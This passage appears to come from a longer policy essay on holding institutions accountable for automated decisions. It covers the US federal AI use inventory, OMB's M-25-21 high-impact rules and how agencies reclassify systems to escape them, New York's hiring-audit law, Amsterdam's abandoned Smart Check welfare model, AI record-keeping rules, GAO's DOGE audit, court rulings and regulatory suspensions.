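In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the person nearest to it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish thinks a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system, protecting the system and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in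 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the focus on those mistakes drew attention away from the automation that had left them unprepared.

Her evidence comes from a few accidents, so it cannot show how often the same thing happens in a benefits office. Operators sometimes deserve the blame. A caseworker who had an hour for the file and never opened it deserves more blame than one who had five minutes, but an agency can tell them apart only if it records workloads.

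### The federal inventory

The least demanding way to make institutions answer for their use of AI is to require them to publish a list of the systems they use. A 2020 executive order required most US federal agencies to do so, and Congress put the requirement into law in 2022. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

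Government Executive calculates that federal AI uses have risen 105% since 2024, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%. Government Executive starts from a 2024 total of 1,757 uses, and Brookings from 2,133. The lower total appears to be the first government-wide count, from December 2024, and the higher one appears to include uses that agencies reported later.

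Neither percentage accurately measures how much the government's use of AI has grown. NASA's entries jumped from 18 to 425, mostly because it had started to list research projects, its spokeswoman told FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The 2024 figure was also unusually low. Officials at NASA and the Department of Energy told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that a clarified definition of research had reduced their totals that year (GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, 2025). Without those two agencies, the rise from the higher baseline is about 40%.

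The public list also has large gaps. It leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The Internal Revenue Service had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, but 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, according to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026).

Common commercial tools get only a collective entry in an agency's report. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), lists 20 kinds of use that an agency can report once, however many of its offices are involved. They include drafting documents, sorting incoming emails and summarising meetings or interviews. OMB allows this because an agency could hardly list every employee who uses a chatbot. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the major agencies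 had each given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

The collective entry leaves out the details that matter most to the people affected, such as which office uses the tool and on whose cases. It would show that a benefits agency summarises meetings with AI, but not that caseworkers do this when they interview claimants. A claimant whose file omits her reason for missing an appointment would learn nothing useful from the entry. Agencies must still list high-impact uses separately, but this depends on somebody noticing that an office tool has begun to affect people's claims.

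So far the inventory has mostly helped outsiders ask better questions. For example, FedScoop used it to show that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app, before the agency had finished assessing the app's impact.

### Minimum practices and the April deadline

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, goes beyond disclosure and sets conditions for using high-impact AI. A federal agency must:

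- test the system before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment, including a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system;
- monitor it for harm;
- train its operators;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

An official must also sign the assessment to accept the risk. This is a sensible response to the problem of many hands, because an investigator would at least know whom to ask first.

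The memo's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt and MiDAS both worked that way, so a federal agency could build a similar system without meeting any of the memo's conditions. The memo also creates no rights for the public, which leaves enforcement to OMB and each agency's own chief AI officer.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these practices for every high-impact use or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the responses in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The VA moved four high-impact uses back to pre-deployment or retired them, and the State Department retired one pilot use.

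Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records system, and the Department of Energy did it for two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Those decisions may well have been correct, but incorrect ones would have freed the agencies from the same requirements. Several large departments had published no update. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted its update in July, FedScoop reported.

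Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required risk information. An outsider cannot tell from a blank field whether anyone ran the test.

### How a system avoids being high-impact

AI counts as high-impact only if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects something such as a person's rights, job or access to services. Agencies have relied heavily on this phrase. They first presumed that 110 uses in the 2025 inventory were high-impact, then decided that they were not. Brookings also found that agencies downgraded 32 uses in 2025 that they had put in the riskier category in 2024, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of these downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies moved eight other uses up to the riskier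 category.

In August 2026 the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) encouraged this reading for hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasons that an AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting it. The minimum practices would therefore not apply to most AI that evaluates applicants for federal jobs. OPM thinks agencies have been too cautious and that AI used alongside human judgement improves hiring.

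OPM's argument holds only if recruiters would have reached the same answers without the tool. Once an agency decides that a tool is not high-impact, M-25-21 no longer requires the agency to test or monitor it, so the agency may never find out whether the tool changed their answers. Independent review also takes staff. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts.

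Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's version of the policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would cover a larger number of harmless tools, but it would be harder to evade.

Agencies can also ask for a waiver. A chief AI officer may waive a practice if following it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. FedScoop found very few waivers in use. One was for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy did not class as high-impact. Waivers may be rare because agencies prefer to reclassify a system as not high-impact. Reclassifying also requires a written explanation, but it exempts the system from all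 seven practices at once and does not need yearly renewal.

A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 broadened the chief AI officer's power, allowing the officer to waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance (FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026)). A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, pointed out that it needs no independent review or public notice and has no expiry date.

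### Bias audits in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent audit, rather than a self-assessment, from employers that use software to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and race. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the software on them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law with fines of up to $1,500 per violation.

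For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for these documents at 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit, but the compliance rate is unknown because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law, uses no such software, or has concluded that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters keep enough discretion.

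An employer whose audit finds low impact ratios has a strong reason to conclude that the law does not apply, since publishing them could lead to a discrimination lawsuit. Even if the employer publishes them, the law does not require it to improve or stop using the software. Pooled results can also hide bias in particular jobs, as they did at pymetrics.

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of these audits for *Auditing Work* (2024). They found that the law's vague definitions had largely left vendors, employers and auditors to decide what it required.

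Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city department had received only two complaints about such software in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants seldom know that software graded them. There is little evidence that the law has led any employer to change or drop a tool.

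### Impact assessments and Amsterdam's Smart Check

An impact assessment is a written study of whom a system may harm and how. Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require one from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, these organizations will have to describe how they plan to use it, whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They must then report the results to a national regulator. The requirement should take effect in December 2027, along with most of the other high-risk rules.

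It will not cover most private employers that screen job applicants. The regulator also does not have to approve the assessment before the system starts, so an agency could describe a bad system accurately and still use it.

Amsterdam voluntarily did much more than this. The city developed a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. According to a 2025 reconstruction of the project by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the developers left out characteristics such as nationality and gender, chose a type of model that staff could inspect, and consulted outside experts. When an early version wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others, the developers changed the weight of cases in the training data until the disparity had largely gone.

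The city then ran the model on live applications for about three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often than others, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. A council that represents benefit recipients had opposed the project all along. Amsterdam dropped it in late 2023, after spending roughly €500,000.

Smart Check is the clearest example of an assessment that changed a deployment. Amsterdam dropped the model because of the results of a live trial. The corrected model had passed its tests on past cases, just as pymetrics' models had passed checks before their release. But nobody outside the city could have forced Amsterdam to act on the trial's results, and a city that badly needed savings might have adjusted the model again and continued. Dropping the model also sent applicants back to caseworkers, who can be biased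 too.

M-25-21 makes such trials easier because it exempts small, short pilots from its minimum practices. The exemption also gives an agency a reason to call a system a pilot. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a pilot at the Small Business Administration that uses AI from Palantir to look for fraud in pandemic loans. The pilot was missing from the agency's inventory. The agency's inspector general believed it was high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The agency accepted the inspector general's recommendations, including one to find a better way to identify high-impact uses.

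### What agencies have to keep

Nobody can reconstruct the housing refusal without records. In August 2026 the National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, told agencies that using AI does not in itself create a federal record. Under its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, prompts and outputs are more likely to count as records if staff rely on them in a decision, share them or save them in an agency system. Rough notes that an employee keeps only for personal convenience do not count.

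Suppose a caseworker asks a chatbot to summarise a claimant's 60-page file. The agency should keep the summary if she pastes it into the claim record and acts on it. But she could also read it, close the window and refuse the claim, which may leave nothing to keep even though she relied on it. The guidance lists prompts and outputs as likely records where an agency has captured and saved them, so an agency that switches off logging will have fewer to preserve. Each agency also decides for itself which material is a record.

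Asad Ramzanali and Margaret Mullins object that agencies can shield their decisions from oversight by not recording how they used AI (*Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, 2026). But keeping every prompt would create a practical problem for the National Archives. Federal AI deals had more than 3.4 million users in May (Will, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, 2026). If each wrote five prompts a day, agencies would have 17 million a day to store, many of them trivial or private. A narrower rule could require agencies to keep any prompt and output that concern an identifiable person's claim, whether or not the caseworker thinks she relied on them.

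The guidance also does not require agencies to keep ordinary commercial software as a record. If a vendor updates its model, an agency may still have the old output but be unable to rerun the old model to find out why it produced that output.

### When agencies refuse to show their records

Records help only if somebody can see them. In September 2026, GAO published the results of an 18-month audit of data access by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in 2025 to cut costs and modernise federal technology. The audit covered access to data, not automated decisions, but someone investigating an algorithm would need the same kind of cooperation.

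GAO's *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026) covers six agencies. Four reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, some of which held sensitive personal information, but did not give GAO enough information to determine how much access the teams had. The VA and the Small Business Administration did not answer GAO's questions about access. According to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026), three agencies cited pending litigation or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding it. A lawyer for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration disputed GAO's authority to do the audit. GAO replied that none of these reasons reduced its legal right to the records. GAO can sue for them but has hardly ever done so.

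Cooperating with an audit does not guarantee that the problems it finds will be fixed. In April, GAO found that a DOGE employee at the Treasury had broad access to three payment systems and that gaps in security controls had contributed to a lapse in protecting information. The bureau that runs the systems agreed with three of GAO's six recommendations but had implemented none of them by September.

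Unlike GAO, a judge can decide that an agency has broken the law. In October, Judge Denise Cote ruled in a similar dispute that OPM had illegally shared millions of employees' records with DOGE (FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026)). She found that the government had given no credible explanation of why DOGE needed personal information to modernise the agency.

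### Courts, compensation and suspension

Courts can also end an automated system. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis for SyRI, which combined data from several Dutch agencies to flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud. The judges held that the law did not adequately protect private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government did not appeal. In the United States, Michigan ended MiDAS's fully automated fraud findings after claimants sued, and SafeRent agreed to limits on how it scores tenants with housing vouchers.

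Lawsuits are slow, however. In Mobley's 2023 case against Workday, the court still hasn't ruled on whether the software discriminates. If a system wrongly refuses 50 claims a week and a court takes two years to rule, the system will have wrongly refused 5,200 claims by then.

Compensation can repair some of the damage, but it deters institutions only if enough people claim it. Suppose screening software saves an employer $40,000 a year and wrongly rejects 500 people, who lose $1,000 each. The employer loses money only if more than 40 of them, or 8%, win full compensation. The incentive is weaker in a public agency because taxpayers pay the compensation, as they did for Robodebt.

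A regulator that can suspend a system can get it changed quickly. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can temporarily or permanently ban an organisation from processing personal data. Italy's authority used this power against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The case did not involve decisions about individuals' jobs or benefits.

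Regulators can also use the power too late. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after false matches had led staff to follow or accuse innocent customers. Rite Aid had already stopped using the technology in 2020.

Suspending a benefits system could delay payments to people who need them. A regulator could limit that harm by suspending only the software's refusals and letting it continue to approve claims. The agency would then pay some ineligible people, which would give it a reason to fix the problem quickly. Innovaccer did something like this in Ohio when it approved every Medicare request until its software was ready.

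### Before or after the harm

| Tool | When it acts | Who can enforce it | Evidence that it changed a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal inventory | Mostly during use | OMB | None that clearly isolates its effect |
| M-25-21's minimum practices | Before and during use | OMB and the agency itself | A few uses paused or retired around April 2026 |
| Local Law 144 audits | Before use, then yearly | A city department | Little |
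| Amsterdam's live trial | Before full use | The city itself | Smart Check dropped |
| Records and GAO audits | Usually after | GAO, with difficulty | None in the DOGE audits |
| Court action | Usually after | Judges | SyRI, MiDAS and SafeRent |
| Suspension | During use | Regulators | ChatGPT in Italy |

Measures that apply before anyone is harmed mostly rely on institutions to judge themselves. Outsiders who can impose consequences usually get involved later, often because someone who was harmed has managed to find out why. Local Law 144 was meant to provide an outside check early, but it let employers decide whether the law covered them.

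A legislature could make an agency's permission to use such a system expire unless the agency publishes the results of a new live trial each year and an outside body accepts them. To keep its software, the housing agency would then have to look for mistakes like those involving the confused tenants, even if nobody had complained. Such trials would cost money and could delay useful systems, so it would make sense to require them only for software that can lead to a refusal, a debt or a penalty.
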